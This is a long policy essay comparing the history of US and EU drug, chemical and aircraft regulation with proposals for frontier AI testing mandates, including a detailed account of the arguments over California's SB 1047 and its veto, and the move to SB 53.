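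He concluded that the data would have looked much the same if Congress had set an arbitrary quota on new drugs. If true, that would be a serious criticism of any approval system. In the invented AI testing mandate described earlier, false alarms cost about $20 million per model, less than the $50 million of harm prevented. If the mandate worked like a quota and held back half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones, false alarms would cost about $500 million.

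Peltzman put the lost benefits of drugs that never reached the market at $300–400 million a year. He put the offsetting savings on ineffective drugs at about $139 million at most, and less than half that if doctors and patients would soon have learned to avoid them. Reduced competition also made other drugs slightly more expensive. He estimated that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans then spent on drugs each year.

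Peltzman's own data give some reasons to doubt his conclusion. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. His model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but it rests on only 15 years of data. New drugs fell by 61% compared with the average before the law, but by only 40% compared with the low point of 27. The apparent improvement in quality deserves more weight than he gave it, since the sample was too small either to rule out chance or to show that the law had no effect. The paper also leaves out safety, though Peltzman reported that a companion study of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the amendments look worse.

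A comparison with Britain avoids some of these problems, because British companies had the same science and British families had suffered from thalidomide too. Peltzman cites figures from William Wardell, who studied the "drug lag" by comparing when drugs became available in each country. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only about half as many. The Cato Institute's *Rx* reports that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It also reports that from 1962 to 1975 the FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat, both after long delays.

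These examples support the view that strict approval leads to deaths, but they are all delayed drugs that turned out well. Europeans also had thalidomide and practolol when Americans did not. Practolol, a British heart drug, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it from general use. A fair count would include harmful drugs as well as beneficial ones and assign a value to each death or injury. An early essay in the Cato Institute's archive acknowledges that there is no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or too reluctantly, partly because the answer depends on values that people may not share.

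More recent evidence suggests that the harm from delay varies widely by product. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A few months' delay matters much more for a vaccine during a pandemic than for the tenth drug of its type. The harm from delay would also vary among AI models, so a single waiting period would be too long for some.

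### The chemical law's trap

Congress treated chemicals very differently from drugs in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. The law divided them into new chemicals, which manufacturers had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before production, and existing ones, which stayed on the market without any safety test. There were about 62,000 existing chemicals when the EPA began its reviews in 1979.

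If the EPA wanted a manufacturer to test one of these chemicals, it had to issue a formal rule. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists what the EPA had to find first. It had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had, or might have, substantial exposure to it.

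The EPA needed evidence of a possible risk to order the tests that would supply that evidence. It could instead show substantial production and exposure, but it still had to gather exposure data, publish a proposal, answer comments and finish the rule, which officials said could take 2 to 10 years and a great deal of money. By 2006 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%. The slow procedure seems to have limited testing as much as the required finding of risk did, so an AI law could drop that finding and still produce few tests if each one required years of rulemaking.

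According to GAO's *Toxic Substances*, by 1991 the EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them. It concluded that three were dangerous but took no regulatory action because it did not believe the risks were significant or unreasonable.

The EPA reviewed new chemicals before they went into production, but often with little evidence. A manufacturer had to notify the agency 90 days before starting production and submit any test data it had, but it did not have to run any tests. Stephenson reported that companies generally did not test voluntarily, and a company that had not tested its chemical had no bad results to report. The EPA therefore estimated a chemical's toxicity from molecules with a similar structure, which was not always accurate. Even so, its reviews led to action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, far more than for chemicals already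 on the market. The power to intervene before sale evidently made a large difference, even though companies had no duty to test.

Defenders of the system answered that compulsory tests would discourage innovation. By one estimate, the missing data would cost about $250,000 per chemical, which a company would have to spend before it knew whether anyone wanted the product. With some 700 new chemicals a year, the total would be about $175 million a year. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, where a developer has already spent $100 million or more on training.

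In 1998 the EPA also began a voluntary programme under which companies would supply basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported, generally in quantities over a million pounds a year. The programme produced much more information than the compulsory rules had. But for more than 200 of the chemicals, companies did not agree to provide data, and the EPA could compel them only by returning to the slow procedure.

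### Asbestos in court

Even when the EPA had evidence, it had to show that a chemical's risk was unreasonable before restricting it. It chose asbestos as a test case because few substances looked easier to ban. In the 1930s, doctors had seen signs of increased cancer among American asbestos workers, and by the 1960s most scientists agreed on the danger. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) gives about 300,000 as a low estimate of American asbestos deaths in the twentieth century. The EPA spent ten years on the rule, compiled a 45,000-page record, and in 1989 banned almost all uses of asbestos.

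Two years later, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court did not dispute that asbestos is toxic. TSCA required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the court interpreted this to mean that the agency had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and calculate the costs and benefits of each stricter one. Under that reading, the EPA could impose a ban only if no milder measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The agency had compared a full ban with no further regulation, and had not calculated what stricter workplace controls would achieve.

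The court also faulted the EPA's arithmetic. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. But banning asbestos pipe would have saved only about three lives, at $43–76 million each. The EPA had counted lives saved over only 13 years, though a young worker could remain at risk for decades after that, and then relied on the uncounted lives to justify the expense. It had also declined to weigh the harm from substitutes, some of which cause cancer.

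Opinions differ on whether the law or the agency was at fault. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defends the ruling as an example of courts preventing wasteful regulation. Many environmental groups and officials concluded that if the EPA could not ban asbestos under TSCA, it could not ban anything. Rothschild disputes this, arguing from archival records that the EPA could have justified the ban if it had quantified all the benefits it knew about, and that a dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should handle asbestos was responsible for much of the failure.

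If Rothschild is right, the burden was heavy but possible to meet for a substance with a century of medical evidence. Regulators have no comparable evidence for a frontier model. To show that a ban was the least burdensome response, an agency would need to estimate how many attacks a model would cause with better filters, with access only for vetted users, and with no release at all. The developer could defeat the ban by pointing to any milder measure that the agency had failed to analyse. Requiring that milder measures be considered is sensible, but it matters a great deal whether the agency or the developer has to analyse them.

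The EPA did not reissue the asbestos ban, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of TSCA. By 2006 it had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under the law.

### The 2016 reform

Congress amended TSCA in 2016. The EPA may no longer consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, the "least burdensome" test is gone, and the agency can require tests by order, without a full rulemaking. It must also make a decision on every new chemical and evaluate existing ones by set deadlines.

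Rothschild describes the bargain that got this passed. States had adopted more than 1,100 laws on chemicals by the 2010s, and manufacturers wanted a uniform national rule instead. Democrats agreed to let federal law override more state rules in exchange for the changes to the EPA's powers. She thinks the Democrats made a poor bargain, since they gave up state protections to remove a cost test that had not been the real obstacle. States have also legislated first on frontier AI, so a similar bargain is possible there.

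The system is still slow despite the new powers. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed. The first ban under the reformed law came in March 2024, when the EPA prohibited several uses of chrysotile, a type of asbestos, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The agency had first announced that it was considering action on asbestos 45 years earlier.

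Companies and public health groups challenged the new ban in the same appeals court, the companies as too strict and the health groups as too weak. Borst (2026), in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, reported that the judges seemed ready to side with the EPA at a hearing in June 2026. The judges asked the challengers for evidence of their right to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026).

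### "No data, no market"

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and put the duty to produce evidence on industry. Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* describes the procedure. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply a dossier on its hazards. If the data don't exist, the company must generate them. Companies that sell the same substance share a registration, so they don't all repeat the same tests.

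For most substances, REACH is much milder than the American drug law, despite the phrase "no data, no market". A company must file data but can then sell the substance without waiting for ECHA to agree that it is safe. Only substances of very high concern that the EU has put on a special list need authorisation. On the ladder of duties for AI, REACH mostly falls between publishing test results and obtaining approval. It is probably a closer precedent for a testing mandate than the FDA.

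REACH produced far more data than TSCA ever did. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reported nearly 90,000 registrations over the ten years that the EU gave companies to register existing chemicals. Industry's costs exceeded expectations, especially for the first deadline, but the European Commission judged in its 2018 review, reproduced by EU Monitor, that the benefits seemed to justify them. Registration costs were in the low billions of euros, while the Commission projected potential health and environmental benefits of around €100 billion over 25–30 years. It said those benefits were only starting to appear at the time.

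Many of the dossiers were poor. ECHA carried out 183 new compliance checks in 2016 and asked for more information in 168 of them, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). About 91% of the dossiers it evaluated that year lacked crucial information. The share among all dossiers may be lower if ECHA chose ones it already suspected, but the checks still show that a company could file an inadequate dossier and keep selling. In 2026 ECHA reported that quality had improved, though the EU Chemicals Platform notes that many substances still await a full evaluation.

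Imports are another weak point. The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that, in 2,603 inspections across 29 countries, one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The Commission had planned to fix this and other gaps by revising the law, but said in April 2026 that it would not pursue the revision in its current term. European manufacturers, under pressure from energy costs and foreign competitors, had asked for stability. A national AI testing mandate could have a similar gap if customers can use foreign models that have never passed the tests.

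American and European experience suggests that the burden of producing data and the burden of proving harm have separate effects. REACH made companies responsible for producing data, and they submitted tens of thousands of dossiers. But European authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a chemical across the market, and that process remains slow. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages.

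### How a frontier model differs from a pill or a solvent

The FDA reviews a particular drug, in a particular form, for a particular condition, and the molecule stays the same after approval. An AI developer can change a model after release by training it further, connecting it to new tools or loosening its filters, and any of these changes may affect the risk. A testing law therefore has to define which changes require a new test. Companies may put off useful fixes if every change requires one, but without any retesting they could test a restricted version and then sell a less restricted one.

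An AI regulator would also have less time. A seven-month drug review, the average before 1962, would take longer than the gap between many frontier releases. A TSCA rule that took even two years to issue would often require tests of a model that the company had already replaced. An AI regulator would have to finish its work within weeks or accept that it was studying past models to learn about future ones.

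AI models resemble chemicals more than drugs in their range of uses. A drug has an approved purpose, though doctors may prescribe it for others, but a solvent may end up in factories, paint and household cleaners. The EPA still has not settled how many of these uses an evaluation must cover. The Biden administration required the agency to evaluate the whole chemical, and Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the agency leave out some uses and exposures. A general-purpose model has endless uses, so a law has to name the dangers that matter, such as help with biological weapons, and require tests for them.

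A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure, but no trial can measure how often an AI model leads to an epidemic. Testers instead measure something related, such as whether the model gives correct answers to a laboratory problem. Mandatory testing can still be useful. Toxicologists also rely on indirect evidence, from animals and similar molecules, because they can't deliberately give people cancer. But a passing result proves less than it does in a good clinical trial, particularly since some users will try to defeat a model's safeguards. They can do this by rewording their questions, a problem that toxicity tests don't have.

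Peltzman's findings apply only partly to AI. He argued that buyers learn from experience, and found that doubtful drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year. A business that buys a useless AI model can learn in the same way, so there is little reason for a law to require proof that models are useful. But a customer who gets a model's help in making a weapon has no reason to stop buying it, and the victims can't stop buying it because they aren't customers. His evidence that slow approval deprived people of good drugs is more relevant, since slow approval could also deprive them of good AI models.

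The chemical backlogs are less worrying as a precedent. The EPA started with 62,000 chemicals and received about 700 new ones a year. A law with a high compute threshold might cover a few dozen models a year, each from a company that can afford the tests. A regulator could examine all of them in some depth if it could hire people who understood them.

The best lesson from the chemical laws may be to require tests once a measurable quantity passes a threshold. Stephenson told Congress that the GAO had recommended letting the EPA require tests, where necessary, once companies made a chemical in substantial quantities. REACH requires data starting at one tonne. Neither trigger depends on anyone first suspecting harm, and a company can't easily dispute how many tonnes it sold. A threshold based on training computation would serve the same purpose for AI, but it is a cruder measure. Tonnage gives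 some indication of how many people a chemical will reach, while training computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. The threshold would also need regular updates as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

### Aircraft and borrowed expertise

AI executives who want a regulator often cite aviation, where a manufacturer must get a new design certified before airlines can fly it. Like a drug, an aircraft has a fixed design and a defined use. Engineers also understand the causes of aircraft failures much better than anyone understands the causes of AI misbehavior, and they have decades of accident investigations to draw on.

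The comparison is most useful as a warning about who does the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in 2017, as an update to a design from the 1960s. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and two of its pilots concealed this from the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

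A frontier AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Formal approval would then put the burden of proof on the developer while leaving the developer's staff to judge much of the evidence. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the aircraft manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with that work.

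## California's SB 1047: the objections to acting on predicted harm

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to test their largest AI models for the ability to cause a catastrophe. No model had caused one, and a California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Between its introduction and the veto, investors, researchers and members of Congress wrote down most of the main arguments against regulating frontier models, and the bill's supporters answered them.

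### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

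The developer's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity.

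Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

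No official had to approve a release. The developer had up to 30 days after the model first went into use to submit a signed statement of compliance. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop a violation, before any harm occurred. Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, stated in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

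Calvin's overview lists what Wiener gave up in August to win support. The amendments removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty of perjury for false certifications and fines for violations that had led to neither harm nor imminent risk. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which affected the burden of proof. Under the earlier wording, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which is a claim about the model. Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, so a developer can meet it and still be wrong about the model.

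The final bill therefore required the developer to produce evidence but left the state to prove in court that the developer had broken the law. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the evidence put the chance of a biological catastrophe anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A developer that had tested the model and taken reasonable care could probably have released it, because the bill gave no number for "unreasonable" risk and the attorney general would have struggled to prove that this risk was unreasonable.

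### "Hypothetical" harms

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill addressed the wrong dangers. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" and gave misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes as examples. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and pointed out that no standardised test could confirm whether a model was capable of critical harm. After the August amendments, Lofgren and a fellow California Democrat, Eshoo (2024), still saw no "sound evidentiary basis" for the core of the bill. They preferred to prevent weapons of mass destruction through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

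In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. He argued that if lawmakers waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but thought them probable enough to justify testing. They added that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. This is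 a weak argument, since a company has to pay for tests and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

Lofgren's two complaints partly undermine each other. If good tests did not exist in 2024, the lack of evidence of danger meant little, and the lack of good tests was a reason to make companies develop better ones. Anthropic (2024) made this point in a letter to Newsom, listing progress in the science of risk reduction among the bill's benefits. The EPA had faced the same circular problem under the old chemical law. Controls on laboratory equipment are a good idea, but they do not address cyberattacks.

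The claim that the harms were speculative has been weakened by what Anthropic reported in 2026 about help with biological weapons and what OpenAI reported about cyberattacks. These findings concern what the models can do, and do not show that anyone has used them to cause mass casualties, but the bill would have required developers to look for such capabilities. Lofgren's complaint that the tests were immature has held up better, since Anthropic's test of influence campaigns was inconclusive.

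### How much does one model add?

Critics who made a more careful version of the objection accepted that a model might help an attacker but questioned how much. Lofgren's letter cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argued for measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting it prevents very little harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, applied similar reasoning to the bill itself. Federal law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, so the firm saw "little marginal benefit" in another law aimed at the technology.

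The bill did take marginal risk into account. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. Calvin explained that the words "ordinary person" were there so that the definition would still cover harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon, even if an expert could have found every paper. The remaining disagreement was over who should measure marginal risk and what to compare the model with.

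Whether a model adds risk can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a group of amateurs has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with textbooks and web searches, and a 3% chance with help from any one of five equally capable models. The five models together add two percentage points of risk, but each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the group would use one of the other four. SB 1047 ruled out this defence because it did not count information available only from other covered models as publicly accessible.

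That comparison seems right for a duty that applies to every developer. It is less suitable for deciding whether to block one model when four equivalents are already on sale. The difference matters more now that some models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have similar cyber abilities. The marginal-risk argument therefore remains a valid way to measure danger, but it does not show that measuring is unnecessary. Andreessen Horowitz's version is weaker, because a law that punishes attackers does not require a developer to find out whether it is helping them.

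### Motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that the bill regulated AI models rather than the products that use them. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for bombs, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and that regulators should examine the blender instead. In TIME, he added that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model.

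The bill required no such guarantee. Wiener described the duty as testing for catastrophic capabilities and taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk if the tests found any. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the bill had no licensing requirement, relied on companies' own assessments, and did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. These replies answer Ng's point about guarantees, but they understate the bill somewhat, because it also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement Wiener's office published after the veto, included Hinton's view that the state needed legislation "with real teeth". That is hard to reconcile with the "light-touch" law that Hinton and his co-signatories had described.

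Anthropic (2024) gave a better answer to the motor comparison in a letter to the Assembly that July. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to stop him. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse. Ng's response was that people regularly find jailbreaks that get past the refusals. But if safeguards are unreliable, it is more important to know what a model can do without them.

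Rules on uses work well when the user is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but badly when the user wants to start an epidemic and would not seek approval. Wiener also saw no need to choose between regulating uses and regulating models, and listed bills on deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions that California was considering alongside his own.

Later practice supports part of Ng's argument. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the public and restricted versions of one model, and the risk depended on who had access and under what conditions. But Anthropic set those conditions itself. A motor maker cannot do that after selling a motor, so the motor comparison fits open-weight models much better.

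### Models that nobody can recall

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released the weights of its models, wrote in a post that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). In an opinion article for *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models and would act defensively if they were liable for misuse. She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to keep a "kill switch", and that students and academics would lose access to the models they study.

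Some of these objections do not apply to the final bill. Andreessen Horowitz had read an earlier draft as requiring developers to be able to shut down covered models even outside their control. The final definition of a full shutdown included only models that the developer controlled. In his reply to Li, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) noted that this exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning also reflected the open-source community's concerns. Li acknowledged that universities' models fell below the main threshold, but she worried that they would cross it if universities ever got enough money.

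The objection is harder to answer for open models. The testing procedure had to cover modifications made after training, including the removal of safeguards. Ng pointed out that there was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training. If tests had shown that such a model could help make a weapon, its developer might have had no adequate safeguard to add, in which case it could not lawfully have released the weights. Bengio did not deny this, and wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use, and that nobody could take back.

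LeCun was therefore partly right. The bill would not have prevented the release of a model that tests had shown to be harmless, but it could have stopped companies from opening the weights of their most dangerous models. Some people will consider that loss acceptable. A federal report that Lofgren cited had recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, but it described the models of mid-2024. The findings of 2026 make the loss easier to justify, because no company would be filtering users' requests to an open model with the same abilities.

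Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that if California restricted a model, someone could publish it elsewhere and Californians could download it. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would have covered most large American companies, which were unlikely to leave such a big market, but not a foreign laboratory that did no business in the state. Later events have not closed this gap, and a national law would have the same one.

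### Cost and delay

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill would soon burden start-ups. Some of the companies it had invested in had already raised well over $100 million to train models. It cited an estimate that the computation used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone.

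That comparison would be a good argument against a threshold based on computation alone, but SB 1047 also required a cost of more than $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $110 million would cost $55 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. More companies might have met the threshold as spending grew, but each would have been able to spend $100 million on computing for a single model. If tests and audits had cost such a company a hypothetical $2 million, they would have added at most 2% to its computing costs. Anthropic, which expected to be covered, thought the burden was probably feasible.

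LeCun also wrote that the bill would significantly slow or stop innovation. It is hard to see how the final text could have stopped innovation, since it imposed no waiting period. Even the American drug law of 1938 had one. Most of the delay would have come from testing, and Wiener often pointed out that the largest developers had already promised governments they would run those tests.

Ng described a less direct effect in a newsletter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*. A company might release a model after taking precautions it believed were reasonable, and a jury might decide years later, when opinion had changed, that they were not. Ng expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to withhold their best models. Calvin responds in the overview that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The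 final bill also told courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. This would have made the standard more predictable, although if every company had been careless, each could have defended itself by citing the others. No court ever applied the bill, so Ng's prediction remains untested.

OpenAI's request in 2026 for mandatory federal testing suggests that the largest companies can bear the cost, but it is weaker evidence about smaller ones. Lofgren and Eshoo had warned that large firms might use their influence over the rules to protect their position, and OpenAI's support for a mandate is consistent with that warning.

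### Anthropic's alternative: liability after harm

In its letter of July 23, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood and asked lawmakers to replace most enforcement before harm with liability after it. Under its proposal, any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had failed to write, publish or follow its plan, had lied about it, or was creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if the catastrophe was an attack carried out by someone else.

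Anthropic argued in its letter that AI safety was too young a field for regulators to know what works. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it. Anthropic therefore wanted companies to experiment with ways of preventing catastrophes that were "still hypothetical".

For the model itself, this proposal is close to a danger-first rule. Release would be the default, the company would not have to prove that its model was safe, and the state would rarely get the chance to prove that it was dangerous. The letter even recommended the proposal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong. After a catastrophe, the people suing would have to show that the company's plan had fallen short of best practice and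 that this had contributed to the harm. They would not have to show that the model could be dangerous, because the catastrophe would be proof of that.

Liability costs little if a model is harmless, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best. But it works poorly when the damage is more than a company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million on prevention, when spending up to $500 million might be worthwhile for society. Victims would also have to trace the attack to a particular model, and compensation could not undo an epidemic.

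People also disagreed about how much the bill already relied on harm. Wiener told two investment firms in a letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic read the bill as allowing large penalties even if no harm occurred. Anthropic was evidently right, since the August amendments restricted those penalties.

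On August 21 Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still objected that the attorney general could seek injunctions before harm occurred, and it worried about how the state would instruct auditors. In the same letter, Anthropic forecast that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three. Its test results from 2026 fit the first forecast, and the company has since changed its position on testing before release.

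### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought California might well need to act without Congress. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

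Newsom did not define that phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how models' abilities have grown and where they are heading. If such a study showed that each generation of models gives more help with weapons than the last, a government could estimate when that help would become dangerous and act before then. This standard of proof requires more than a bare possibility of harm but less than actual harm, which places it between the supporters' case and Lofgren's.

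The data for a trajectory analysis would be hard to get, because the analysis needs comparable test results from successive models, and developers had most of them. SB 1047 would have made developers run tests, keep records that outsiders could use to repeat them, and report the outcome of their assessments to the attorney general. By rejecting the bill for lacking an empirical basis, Newsom gave up one way of getting that evidence. He could point to developers' voluntary work with the federal AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but they were free to stop taking part. He also did not explain how much evidence would be enough or who would have to provide it, although his two demands are compatible only if someone has a duty to produce it.

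Newsom's best objection was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law covering only expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained for $20 million, however dangerous, unless its developer had made it by fine-tuning a covered model on a sufficient scale. This objection supports covering more models, but Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted the law to consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. That would make sense for a model that screens patients, but it could miss a model that helps someone design a pathogen through an ordinary chat interface.

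Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, observed that the safety protocols Newsom called for were the bill's main requirement. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng welcomed the veto as a win for evidence-based regulation. He quoted the phrase about trajectory analysis but left out Newsom's statement that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

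Newsom then set out to get the analysis he had asked for. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work with Li and other researchers on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the working group Newsom convened was also meant to recommend workable rules. Meanwhile, Wiener prepared a second bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure.

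## California's second attempt: disclosure as a way to get evidence

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 faced the same timing problem. Lawmakers may target the wrong risk if they write a rule early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The International AI Safety Report, a research survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. It resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but the newer concern is speed. If a dangerous ability can appear between one model and the next, lawmakers may never have good evidence before the harm happens.

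California responded with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law makes developers disclose evidence about their models' risks, which lawmakers can use to decide what to require next. Lawmakers do not have to agree first on how dangerous the models are.

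### The call for evidence

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to conditions in society. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further and opposed any departure from existing regulation until people understood the marginal risks.

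The word "committal" makes the researchers' position milder than it first appears. Like Sunstein's idea of matching the response to the evidence, their position would allow a disclosure law on fairly weak evidence. Casado's would not, since a disclosure law also departs from existing regulation.

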